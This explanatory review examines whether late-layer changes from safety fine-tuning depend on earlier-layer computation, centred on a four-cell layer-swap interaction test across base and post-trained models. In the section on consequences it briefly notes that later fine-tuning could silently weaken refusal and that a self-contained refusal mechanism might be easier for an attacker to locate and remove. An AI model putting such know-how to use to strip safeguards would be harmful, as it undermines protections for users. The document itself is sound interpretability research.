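# Do the late-layer changes made by safety fine-tuning depend on earlier computation?

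## What safety fine-tuning changes, and the two accounts of a late-layer change

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. The result of pretraining is the base model, and further training turns it into a post-trained model. Both models have the same number of layers and the same kinds of matrices in each layer, so researchers can compare them piece by piece. Many who do so find the largest differences in the late layers, those nearest the output. These changed layers might work with the internal state that the base model already produces, or they might have little effect unless post-training has also changed the state they receive from earlier layers.

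### From prompt to refusal

A model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of several dozen layers it then computes a vector for every token position, called the hidden state. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector and adds to it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the hidden states after layer l, and fₗ is what that layer computes. The running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to it stays available to every later layer, unless a layer in between cancels it.

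Each layer's computation has two parts. Attention lets a position draw on the states of earlier positions, never later ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position on its own. Every position produces a key, which determines how strongly later positions draw on it, and a value, which is the content they receive. Models write one token at a time, so the software stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that information about a text can reach the answer only through the positions that follow the text. "Earlier" can therefore mean an earlier position or an earlier layer. The question about late-layer changes concerns layers, though positions turn out to matter too.

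After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Researchers often summarise a behaviour as a logit margin, which is the logit of one token minus the logit of another. For refusal, this might be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Increasing the margin by one multiplies the odds of the first token against the second by about 2.7.

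Evaluators can measure refusal by giving a model a set of harmful requests and counting how many it declines. It is better to include harmless requests too, since a model that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Evaluators can also measure the margin at the first token of the reply. The margin is sensitive and takes little compute to measure, but it covers only one token, and a reply that opens with an apology can still go on to comply.

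### The stages of post-training

Developers usually start post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For safety, some of those responses are refusals. Preference optimisation follows, and trains the model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to score answers as people would, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT followed by preference optimisation as the typical route for safety. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

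The chat model that a laboratory releases has usually gone through several of these stages, with lessons on helpfulness, format and tone mixed in among the lessons on refusal. So a comparison between a base model and its released chat version picks up a good deal more than safety fine-tuning. Researchers who want a cleaner comparison run a small fine-tune of their own, often with LoRA. This method freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a product of two thin matrices that it adds to W:

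W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, with r far smaller than d. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the trainable share at less than 1% of a model's parameters. LoRA restricts the form of the change but not which layers can change, since an experimenter can add the small matrices to every layer.

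### Three questions inside "where"

Asking where safety fine-tuning changed a model can mean asking which weights changed, at which layer a researcher can read or control the difference, or what earlier state the changed layers depend on. These questions can have different answers for the same model, and much of the confusion about late layers comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

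Subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward shows which ones changed. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the size of the weight change from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) grows with depth. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last. Reinforcement learning seems to change the weights differently. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints and found that reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO) changed only 5–30% of the parameters, spread about evenly over nearly all layers, while SFT changed 85–94%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also reports much smaller weight changes from reinforcement learning than from SFT on two Qwen2.5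 models. *GRRR* (2026) examines base models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and finds that SFT accounts for nearly the whole size of the update.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), however, reports that about 98% of parameters changed in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B, including the one trained by reinforcement learning. Such counts depend on the threshold for "unchanged" (Mukherjee and colleagues ignore differences of up to 0.00001), so comparing the sizes of the updates is probably safer. But the same paper also found that the total change from reinforcement learning was close to that from SFT.

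The layers whose weights change most in fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Zhao and colleagues also trained LoRA matrices in one part of the network at a time, and training the middle gave the best results on a mathematics benchmark. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, training a single intermediate fifth of the layers gave 37.5% accuracy, against 28% for training all layers together. Training only the top fifth, where weights change most when all layers are trained, did worse than training everything (13.5% against 19% on the 1-billion-parameter model). *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) similarly found that gains in accuracy correlated best with weight changes around the middle of the network. None of this work measured refusal.

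To read a difference between the two models, researchers compare their hidden states or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the states. To control the difference, they replace or edit the states at one layer and observe the output, a method called activation patching. Probing and patching can point to different layers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested how models identify the noun that is the understood subject of a later verb. In base models, patching could restore correct behaviour at the same layer where a probe found the answer, but in instruction-tuned models the patching layer was about ten layers later.

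Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a difference between two models at layer 30 includes differences introduced by earlier layers and the effects of those differences on the layers in between. Zhao and colleagues found that the average hidden states of the base and SFT versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model stayed close together for most of the depth and separated sharply in the final five layers. The late layers could have learned something by themselves, or they could equally be amplifying a small early difference that the similarity measure barely registers.

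The weights and the readable difference don't show what earlier state the changed layers depend on. Finding that out requires combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other, a pairing that training never produced.

### The two accounts, and a third possibility

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two accounts of a late-layer change learned in post-training. It may be a portable late change, which is useful on its own and works on the state the base model supplies. Or it may be a state-dependent late change, which works mainly inside its own checkpoint because the earlier layers there prepare the state it relies on.

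Suppose a researcher replaces a post-trained model's late layers with the base model's, then restores the post-trained layers, which raises the refusal margin by 3 logits (the numbers here are invented). The researcher then keeps the base model's early layers and swaps its late layers for the post-trained ones. If the change is portable, the margin should again rise by about 3 logits. If it is state-dependent, the margin should rise by much less, perhaps by half a logit. Zhou's four-cell test measures both effects. Most studies of a single checkpoint report only the first, which fits both accounts equally well. Real cases can fall anywhere between these extremes, and the answer may depend on where the late layers are taken to begin, because "late" has no fixed meaning. Zhou's main comparisons divide the network at roughly 60% of its depth, while the shift that Zhao and colleagues describe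 is in about the last fifth.

Every late-layer change depends on earlier computation in one sense, because late layers work only on what earlier layers produce. A portable change depends on early computation that pretraining built and post-training left usable. For example, a portable refusal mechanism might rely heavily on a harmfulness feature by which the base model already separates dangerous requests from innocent ones, with safety fine-tuning merely connecting that feature to the words of a refusal. A state-dependent change relies on early computation that post-training altered. Deleting the harmfulness feature from the early layers of a post-trained model would damage refusal on either account, so that experiment cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, an experiment has to feed the base model's own state into the post-trained late layers.

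Both accounts assume that something decisive happens late, but safety fine-tuning could instead alter an early or middle layer so that the rest of the network, even with its original weights, produces a refusal. In the invented example, exchanging the late layers would then have little effect on either state, and the base model's late layers would refuse when given the post-trained early state. There is evidence for this pattern in other behaviours. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. The ten early attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) with the strongest effects after tuning have an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Laubrock combined layers from base and SFT checkpoints and traced changes in two kinds of judgment, whether an AI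 had written a text and whether a negated statement was true, to the early and middle layers. Neither study concerns refusal, so they show that post-training can work this way but not whether safety fine-tuning usually does.

### What hangs on the answer

Developers sometimes want to transfer a learned behaviour between models with the same base, or to repair a model by replacing a few of its layers. If refusal comes from a portable late change, copying the late layers should transfer most of the behaviour. If it comes from a state-dependent change, the copied layers will receive a state they cannot use properly, and the developer will have to copy the early layers too or retrain.

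Models often go through further fine-tuning after release, which can weaken safety behaviour. If refusal is state-dependent, later training can weaken it by shifting the early state while the late weights stay unchanged, so someone who inspected only the late layers would see nothing wrong. A portable change should at least survive if the early layers drift back towards the base model. That is weaker than general robustness, because later training may push the early state somewhere else. But a self-contained mechanism might also be easier for an attacker to find and remove.

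### Why people expected a shallow change

The expectation that safety fine-tuning makes a shallow change to an otherwise intact model goes back largely to two papers from 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 selected prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Thirteen examples can hardly teach a model what harm is, so it presumably learned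 most of that in pretraining.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned model write an answer, then gave the base model the same text up to each position and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, across 1,000 examples, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. The models disagreed mostly on stylistic words and mostly near the start of an answer. *Nudging* (2024) applied a similar analysis to Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B and found that disagreement rises where the base model is uncertain.

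The 77.7% figure can overstate how similarly the two models handle refusal. Words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However" were among those that shifted most. The comparison also has the base model continue an answer that the tuned model has already begun, and a base model given "I'm sorry, but I" is likely to continue the refusal. Two models could therefore agree on nearly every token of a refusal and still differ completely on whether to refuse.

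Neither paper discusses layers. A change can be called superficial because it needs few examples, alters few tokens or changes few parameters, but none of these implies that it happens near the output. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly object that the hypothesis has lacked a precise definition and that its supporters have argued for it on seemingly unrelated grounds. They propose an information measure instead, defining a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights. They found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that adapt a model to strong performance on some tasks. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. This supports the idea that the abilities were already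 in the pretrained model, but it also suggests that post-training accomplishes a lot. It doesn't show which layers post-training changes, since a short program can alter any layer.

Other results narrow the hypothesis further. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reported that 1,000 task-specific examples gave much better results than 1,000 LIMA examples on mathematics and multi-step questions, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the token studies suggested. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were few but spread across almost every layer. Laubrock found that the models' representation of the text they were judging changed little after pretraining, which fits the hypothesis, but that the change in how they used that representation began well before the final layers.

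## Crossing the early and late layers of two checkpoints: the four-cell test

Zhou proposes a four-cell test that splits a base model and a post-trained model at the same depth and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. Two combinations are the original models, and the other two are hybrids.

### Running the four combinations

The test starts by finding the first position where the two models predict different next tokens. Both models receive the same prompt, without the markers that a chat interface adds, and the procedure compares their most probable next tokens. If the tokens match, it appends the shared token and compares again. It stops at the first mismatch, where the post-trained model's token becomes t⁺ and the base model's token becomes t⁻. The text up to that point is identical for both models, so Zhou can exchange hidden states between them position by position.

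Next comes the cut. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the late part runs from layer 19 to the end. Let U be the hidden states that enter the late part, and L the late layers themselves. The subscript B marks the base model and D the post-trained model, or descendant. The quantity of interest is the logit margin between the two tokens:

Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

Running all four combinations gives two measurements of the same swap, in which the post-trained late layers replace the base model's late layers:

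Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

Δ_B is the effect of the swap on the base model's early state, and Δ_D is its effect on the post-trained model's own early state. The interaction is the difference between them:

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

C is near zero for a portable late change and positive for a state-dependent one.

Zhou replaces the hidden state at every position, and the late layers then compute their own keys and values from it, so a hybrid never reads a KV cache left over from the other model. All four cells also use the post-trained model's final normalisation and output matrix, so a difference between cells can't come from the conversion into logits.

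Written out in full, the interaction is

C = Y(U_D, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

and this expression stays the same if early and late trade places. C therefore also measures how much more the early change achieves when the post-trained late layers follow it. Strictly, a positive C means that the two changes do more together than the sum of what each does alone. "The late change depends on the early one" is a fair description of that, but so is the reverse.

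### A toy case

Suppose the early layers output a single number, the signal, and the late layers multiply it by a gain to produce the margin, Y = gain × signal. Suppose also that post-training raises the signal from 1 to 3 and the gain from 0.5 to 2.

| | Base late layers (gain 0.5) | Post-trained late layers (gain 2) | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base state (signal 1) | 0.5 | 2 | Δ_B = 1.5 |
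| Post-trained state (signal 3) | 1.5 | 6 | Δ_D = 4.5 |

C is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. In this model, C always equals the change in gain times the change in signal, which here is 1.5 × 2.

The late change loses two thirds of its effect on the base state, so it counts as state-dependent. But the post-trained late layers quadruple the margin in both rows, and the gain in logits is smaller in the first row only because the signal there is weaker. On a logarithmic scale, the two swaps would have equal effects and C would be zero. C can therefore be positive merely because post-training makes the early layers amplify the right signal, which the base model already computes, without adding any new kind of information.

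If the signal is instead 1 in both models, both rows contain 0.5 and 2. Swapping the late layers adds 1.5 in each row, so C is 0. The late change has the same effect with either model's early layers, but deleting the signal would still bring every cell to zero, so C = 0 doesn't mean that the late layers don't depend on earlier computation.

If the base signal is 0 and the post-trained signal is still 3, both cells in the first row are 0, so Δ_B is 0 and C equals all of Δ_D, 4.5. The difference from the first case would matter a good deal to someone who wanted to copy the late layers into the base model. With a weak signal, the copied layers have a third of their full effect, and strengthening the signal would supply the rest, but with no signal they have no effect. C is positive in both cases, so its sign alone doesn't distinguish them. Zhou recommends reporting C and Δ_B together.

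C can also be negative. If post-training raises the gain but lowers the signal, the swap has more effect on the base state than on the post-trained one.

### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou ran the test on seven released models descended from Llama-3.1-8B, using the same cut and the same 1,400 prompts. The prompts cover facts, reasoning, formatting, conversation and style, and 150 of them concern safety.

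| Post-trained model | Further training | C (logits) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics | −0.535 | −0.670 to −0.413 |
| Tulu SFT | First stage of the Tulu 3 series | +0.458 | +0.415 to +0.499 |
| R1-Distill | Training on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | +1.391 | +1.274 to +1.507 |
| Meta Instruct | Meta's own instruction tuning | +1.570 | +1.447 to +1.693 |
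| Hermes-3 | General instruction tuning | +1.646 | +1.561 to +1.735 |
| Tulu DPO | Tulu SFT plus preference optimisation | +1.732 | +1.641 to +1.830 |
| Tulu Final | Tulu DPO plus reinforcement learning on checkable answers | +2.202 | +2.091 to +2.322 |

A bigger late change does not necessarily need more support from the early layers. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raise the margin by 3.430 logits after the base model's early state and by 3.275 after OpenMath2's own. The interaction is −0.154, with an interval that includes zero (−0.450 to +0.128). So a large late change that training clearly produced can work just as well on the state of a model that never had that training. The type of prompt doesn't explain this, because the instruction-tuned descendants had a mean C of +1.670 on the same prompts.

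OpenMath2's late change looks portable for the first token, but the result is less clear over longer stretches of text. When Zhou scored fixed continuations of up to eight tokens after the disagreement, the interaction C on mathematics was −4.67 with the post-trained model's output matrix and +1.81 with the base model's. Because the sign depends on which output matrix is used, it would be unwise to rely on either figure.

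The three Tulu models are successive checkpoints of one training run. On prompts about instructions and formatting, the SFT checkpoint's late layers add 0.608 logits when run on the base model's state and 0.895 when run on their own model's state. The figures are 1.065 and 2.196 for the DPO checkpoint, and 1.041 and 2.407 for the final one. The last training stage increased only the effect on the model's own state.

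Zhou also measured the interaction across training stages using a fixed pair of tokens, the base model's choice and the final model's. The SFT checkpoint had 29% of the final interaction in Tulu 3 and 40% in OLMo 2, and the DPO checkpoint had 84% and 85%. These results don't establish that preference optimisation creates most of the dependence, because each checkpoint includes the effects of all earlier training and nobody ran the stages in another order. The SFT checkpoints also picked the final model's token in only 57% and 61% of cases, so they had acquired less of the preference whose dependence the test measures.

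To test whether any further training makes the late layers depend on the new early state, Zhou continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, once on code and once on biomedical text. Both runs improved prediction of unseen text from their own field, lowering the loss by 4.66% for code and 4.81% for biomedicine. On the common prompts, C was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model. On prompts from its own field, the code model stayed near zero (+0.027), but the biomedical model reached +0.283. Further training alone is therefore not enough to produce the interactions seen in the instruction-tuned models, and a dependence can appear on some prompts but not others. These controls are weaker than they look because Zhou reports C for them but not the two swap effects. If the late layers barely changed, C would be near zero regardless of what they relied on.

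The seven released models differ in data, objective and amount of training, so we can't tell from their order in the table which of these differences produces the dependence. Zhou's controlled training experiment, in which two fine-tunes learn identical responses, addresses this question more directly.

### Five base and instruction-tuned pairs

The second set of results covers five pairs from four developers, with 600 prompts and a cut at about 60% of the depth. Zhou fixed the cut before running the combined analysis. C was positive in every pair:

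- Llama-3.1-8B: +1.253
- Qwen2.5-32B: +1.302
- Qwen3-4B: +1.464
- OLMo-2-7B: +1.847
- Mistral-7B: +2.534

Averaged over the five pairs with equal weight, the swap added 0.759 logits after the base state and 2.439 after the post-trained state, for a mean C of +1.680 (1.603 to 1.757). The interval comes from resampling prompts, so it describes these five pairs and not instruction-tuned models in general. None of the pairs uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks.

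On the base state, the late layers keep about 31% of their effect (20% to 44% across the pairs). This is close to the one third in the toy case, where amplification accounted for all of C. The averages are equally consistent with a base state that lacks something the late layers need and one that has a weaker version of the same signal.

The share also depends on the prompts. On a set with more questions about facts and reasoning, C was similar (+1.812), but the post-trained late layers lowered the margin by 1.176 logits when given the base state, pushing the output away from the token that the post-trained model prefers. When given the post-trained state, they must have raised the margin by about 0.64 logits, since the two effects differ by C.

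The margin shifts by 4.991 logits on average between the intact base model and the intact post-trained one. The late swap alone accounts for 0.759 of that and the interaction for 1.680. The remaining 2.55 logits, about half of the shift, come from exchanging only the early state and keeping the base model's late layers. This fits the possibility that post-training has much of its effect earlier in the network and that the original late layers turn the result into words. Zhou warns against treating the interaction's share as a breakdown of behaviour in general. The split would also change if the network were divided at a different depth, and "early" here covers everything below 60% of the depth, including the middle layers.

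Other measurements also suggest that the final layers depend a good deal on changes that post-training made in the middle layers. In three of the pairs, Zhou moved the cut to just before the last two or three layers and built the hybrid from the base state and the post-trained final layers. The hybrid's margin was 5.147 logits below that of the intact post-trained model. Replacing the feed-forward blocks in a middle stretch of the network with the post-trained versions recovered 1.714 of those logits. Putting base blocks in the middle of the intact post-trained model lowered its margin by 3.570 logits.

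When the late feed-forward blocks run on the base model's state, the changes in them raise the margin for t⁺ by just 0.004. Within the post-trained model, however, the late blocks contribute 0.986 logits to that margin, against 0.136 for the middle blocks and −0.085 for the early ones. Someone with only this checkpoint would reasonably conclude that the learned preference is in the late blocks.

The same kind of swap looks much more portable by another measure. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, decoded a next-token prediction after each layer and measured how far it was from the model's final prediction. Instruction-tuned models stay further from their final prediction until later in the network. Putting their late feed-forward blocks into base models increased this distance in the late layers by 0.34 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), while putting base blocks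 into the instruction-tuned models reduced it by 0.51. Random changes of matched size added only 0.003. So about two thirds of the effect on when a prediction settles carries over to the base model, but hardly any of the effect on which of the two tokens is more likely.

### From margins to tokens and answers

A difference of a logit or two doesn't always change what a model writes, but in the five pairs, swapping in the post-trained late layers changed the most probable token in 48.6% of cases after the base state and 52.9% after the post-trained state. The swap made t⁺ the most probable token in 22.3% of cases after the base state and 51.3% after the post-trained state. So when the post-trained late layers change the output on their own early state, they nearly always change it to the token the full model would choose. On the base state they change the output almost as often, but more than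 half of those changes are to a different token.

Zhou then used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to test whether such tokens affect the rest of an answer. At the first disagreement over a word with real content, Zhou forced either the post-trained model's token or the base model's, let the post-trained model finish, and marked the answer without counting the forced token. Meta Instruct answered 74.9% of 1,120 problems correctly after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's. For Tulu Final the figures were 80.9% and 78.4% on 1,243 problems.

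These gains are modest and come from the intact post-trained model. Because the experiment never uses a hybrid to generate a whole answer, it shows that the disputed tokens affect the outcome but not that C predicts accuracy.

Eight-token continuations are closer to whole replies. For four instruction-tuned descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction was +1.50 for the first token and +2.71 with eight further tokens. The loss of prompts whose continuations were too short doesn't explain this increase, because the first-token interaction on the remaining prompts was only +1.17. When the post-trained model's continuation was scrambled, C fell to +0.87. The dependence evidently extends past the first token, though the hybrids were only used to score text that the original models had generated.

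### Are the hybrids too unnatural to trust?

Patching may put a network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and its output may then reveal little about how it normally works. Zhou cites a guide to activation patching by Heimersheim and Nanda and a study by Makelov and colleagues for this concern. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises the Makelov study as showing that patching part of a hidden state can succeed through a normally dormant parallel pathway, and notes that Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push a network's states outside their natural range. It also constructs synthetic examples in which such states activate hidden pathways while the behaviour still appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

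Zhou's test replaces the complete state, so every state in it is one that a real model produced, and only the pairing of state and late layers is artificial. But the post-trained late layers never received base states during their later training, so a small Δ_B might only mean that the hybrid malfunctions. Both hybrids are subtracted in the formula for C, so anything that generally disfavors t⁺ in mismatched pairs will raise C. The top-token results are consistent with this concern, since the late layers readily change the output on the base state but often don't produce the target.

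The objection partly restates the finding, because late layers that malfunction on the base state do depend on the altered one. The important question is whether they fail because the base state lacks something specific to the learned behaviour or because of a trivial mismatch, and most of Zhou's checks are relevant to this.

The most basic check is to patch a model's own state back into itself. This reproduces the original logits exactly, so a fault in the patching code is unlikely. Replacing the post-trained model's output matrix with the base model's barely changes C, from +1.680 to +1.704.

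A second possibility is that post-training rotated the coordinates of the hidden state, so that the same information lies along different directions. The late layers would then misread the base state only because of the change in coordinates. Zhou fitted the best rotation between the two models' states on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. C was +1.609 without the rotation and +1.615 with it. This rules out a single global rotation as the explanation, but not a more complicated change of coordinates.

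The size of the patch could also explain the differences in C. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* mentions earlier work showing that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and the patched state. The heavily trained checkpoints may have a high C only because their early states are far from the base model's, while those of the lightly trained code and biomedical models stayed close. Zhou tested patches with the same magnitude but with their entries shuffled and some signs flipped, and these produced 0.31 times the observed effect. Magnitude alone therefore doesn't explain the full effect, but 0.31 is not negligible, and distance may partly explain the ranking of the seven descendants.

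Adding the missing part of the state back gives better evidence for a specific dependence. For five Llama-3.1-8B descendants, Zhou took the difference between the post-trained and base states at layer 29 and found its 256 main directions on one set of prompts. Adding the part of the difference along those directions to the hybrid restored 63% of the missing margin on other prompts. Adding the entire difference restored 93%, random changes restored nothing, and reversing the sign made the margin much worse. The late layers therefore depend on a structured shift in the state. Differences taken from other descendants of the same base also had some effect, so the shift is not specific to one training run.

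The location of the cut matters less than one might fear. C was positive in all five pairs at every depth that Zhou tried, with these averages:

| Late layers begin at | Mean C (logits) |
|---|---|
| 40% of depth | +1.667 |
| 50% | +1.795 |
| 60% | +1.692 |
| 70% | +1.418 |
| 80% | +1.146 |
| 90% | +0.843 |
| Final layer only | +0.340 |

This rules out one lucky choice of boundary as the source of the result. Swapping fewer layers has less effect on any state, so the decline towards the output doesn't show that the last layers are more portable.

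At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first, so the headline figures overstate the interaction at a typical disagreement by nearly a factor of two. When Zhou scored the same two tokens at a position before the models disagreed, only 3% of the interaction remained, so labelling one token as the post-trained model's choice doesn't by itself produce a positive C. The interaction was +1.51 at disagreements in text written by the instruction-tuned models alone and +1.49 in text written by the base models alone, so the shared prefix isn't responsible. The interaction also stayed positive in cases where the state at the cut did not yet favour t⁺, so the early layers had not always determined the choice by then.

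Zhou seems right to claim only that these checks support a local difference in how a late change uses the state before it, and to concede that they don't turn hybrid runs into natural ones. The checks make it unlikely that coding errors, rotated coordinates or a convenient choice of layer or token explain the result. They do much less to rule out amplification. Zhou also moved the state gradually from the base version to the post-trained one and found that the late layers' effect grew smoothly. This counts against a breakdown of the hybrid, but the toy case with a stronger signal also predicts it.

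### How little of the evidence concerns refusal

Of the 600 prompts in the five-pair comparison, 150 concern safety, and half of those are harmless requests that a model should answer. The other 75, one in eight of all the prompts, are harmful requests. Zhou gives no separate C for the harmful requests or for the safety prompts as a whole.

The overall average of 1.68 logits gives almost no information about C on the harmful requests. If C were zero on all of them, meaning refusal was entirely portable, the other 525 prompts would need to average only 1.92 logits to produce that figure. If C were 6 logits on the harmful requests, the others would average 1.06. Both averages are ordinary given the range across models and prompt sets.

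Even a separate figure for harmful requests would need careful interpretation, because the first token on which two models disagree might be a line break or a choice of opening word that has no bearing on whether the reply refuses. The prompts also lack the chat markers that normally surround a request to a post-trained model, and refusal may work differently without them.

One result isolates safety, though it isn't an interaction. Zhou repeated the forced-token experiment on the larger set's 150 safety prompts, using 747 disagreements across descendants of Llama-3.1-8B. Starting with the post-trained model's token instead of the base model's raised the safety score of the rest of the reply by 3.9 percentage points (1.4 to 6.6). So the choice of token affects safety, but the intact post-trained model mostly behaves the same way with either one. The margin at a single token is probably a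 poor stand-in for refusal, and it would be more direct to compute the interaction from counts of refusals in whole replies.

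## Training experiments that control what the model learns

Dependence on the early state varies among the released models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, but these models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, so researchers have to train models themselves and change one thing at a time.

### The same responses, requested in two ways

Zhou trained pairs of LoRA fine-tunes to give the same responses to differently worded prompts. Each example is a short problem with a known answer, which the model must give in one of four output modes: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed spelling. In the familiar arm, the prompt asks for the mode in ordinary English. In the novel arm, the prompt instead contains an arbitrary code, such as "::DAX::", that means nothing to the base model. Each code always stands for the same mode. Both arms use the same problems, optimiser, LoRA settings and number of updates.

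Zhou trained three such pairs on Qwen3-4B-Base and three on Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different random seed. Each fine-tune used 1,928 examples. Zhou tested the pairs on 117 new problems in all four modes (468 cases) and measured the interaction C at the first token of the response.

| Pair | Qwen: C with familiar request → novel code | Qwen: shift | Llama: C with familiar request → novel code | Llama: shift |
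|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.83 → +3.88 | +3.05 | −4.55 → −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Second | +0.37 → +9.87 | +9.50 | −6.22 → −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Third | +1.58 → +5.71 | +4.13 | −3.82 → +2.91 | +6.73 |

The shift was positive in all six pairs. It averaged +5.56 logits on Qwen (95% interval 3.07 to 9.47) and +4.18 on Llama (2.11 to 6.70). Every fine-tuned model used the requested mode at least 99.8% of the time, and the weights changed by almost the same amount in both arms, so neither a failure to learn the codes nor a larger update explains the result.

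Training could have produced a portable late change instead. The base model's state also contains the tokens of the code, so the late layers could have learned to read the code directly and choose the format on their own.

The negative values on Llama mean that the late change works better on the base model's state. One possible reason is that the early and late changes partly duplicate each other, so once either has pushed the model towards JSON, the other adds less. If so, the novel code may have reduced the duplication on Llama without making the late change state-dependent, since C still averaged −0.68 in the novel arm. The experiment shows that the way a prompt requests a behaviour can alter the dependence, which is all Zhou claims. It does not show that learning a new cue always produces a state-dependent change.

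Zhou also changed C's comparison token partway through the analysis. It was originally the wrong token that the base model ranked highest under each arm's own prompt. Because the prompts differ, the two arms had the same comparison token in only 2 of the 468 cases. Before pooling the results, Zhou switched to the base model's highest-ranked wrong token on a prompt that doesn't request a mode, which is the same for both arms, and rescored the one run that predated the correction. The change seems reasonable because the original choice was clearly faulty, but the size of the effect depends on the comparison token. Using only the logit of the correct token, the shift on Llama was almost unchanged at +4.13, so it looks robust. On Qwen it fell to +2.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05, so it could be quite small.

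Zhou interprets the difference as an effect of routing. An ordinary instruction already evokes the right mode in the base model, so the late layers receive a state they can use. With a new code, the model must first recognise the code and connect it to a mode, and the late change may then rely on early layers that have learned to do this.

The late layers evidently learned a lot about the codes too, so the early layers can't only be translating the code into the state that an English instruction would have produced, with the rest of the network working as before. If they were, the base model's late layers would do almost as well on the translated state as the fine-tuned ones, and swapping them would achieve little. On the fine-tune's own early state, however, swapping in the fine-tuned late layers made the correct token the top prediction much more often in the novel arm than in the familiar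 arm, by 52.7 percentage points on Qwen and 41.0 on Llama.

### Early task representations and later pathways

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for routing. They studied OLMo 2 models on pairs of tasks with the same query but different instructions, such as naming an animal's typical colour or saying whether it can fly. They gave the model the query with a filler token in place of the instruction, then patched in the hidden state from the instruction's last token. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking. Patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of patching each one separately, so testing one layer at a time can understate a layer's importance.

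Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced the most influential routes from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. For three of the tasks, almost the same attention heads were active in layers 0 to 3, but the patterns diverged in later layers. They conclude that the early layers build a compact representation of the task, which selects the pathway that later layers use. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tracing follows only the position each head attends to most and involves no intervention.

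They also report that the pretrained model builds the same representations, but that these select a pathway only after instruction tuning. Taken literally, this means the late change should be portable, because the tuned late layers should be able to use the base model's representation. However, Zhou found a clearly positive interaction for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair, though on different prompts. Both results could hold if the base and tuned representations identify the task equally well but differ in something else that the later layers use. Patching the base model's representation into the tuned model would test this directly.

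### A thin wrapper and a filter for unsafe inputs

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether fine-tuning changes a model's abilities or only how the model uses them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues argued in 2023 that it mostly leaves the abilities in place and adds a thin wrapper that changes how the model uses them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that fine-tuning reuses existing abilities rather than introducing new ones.

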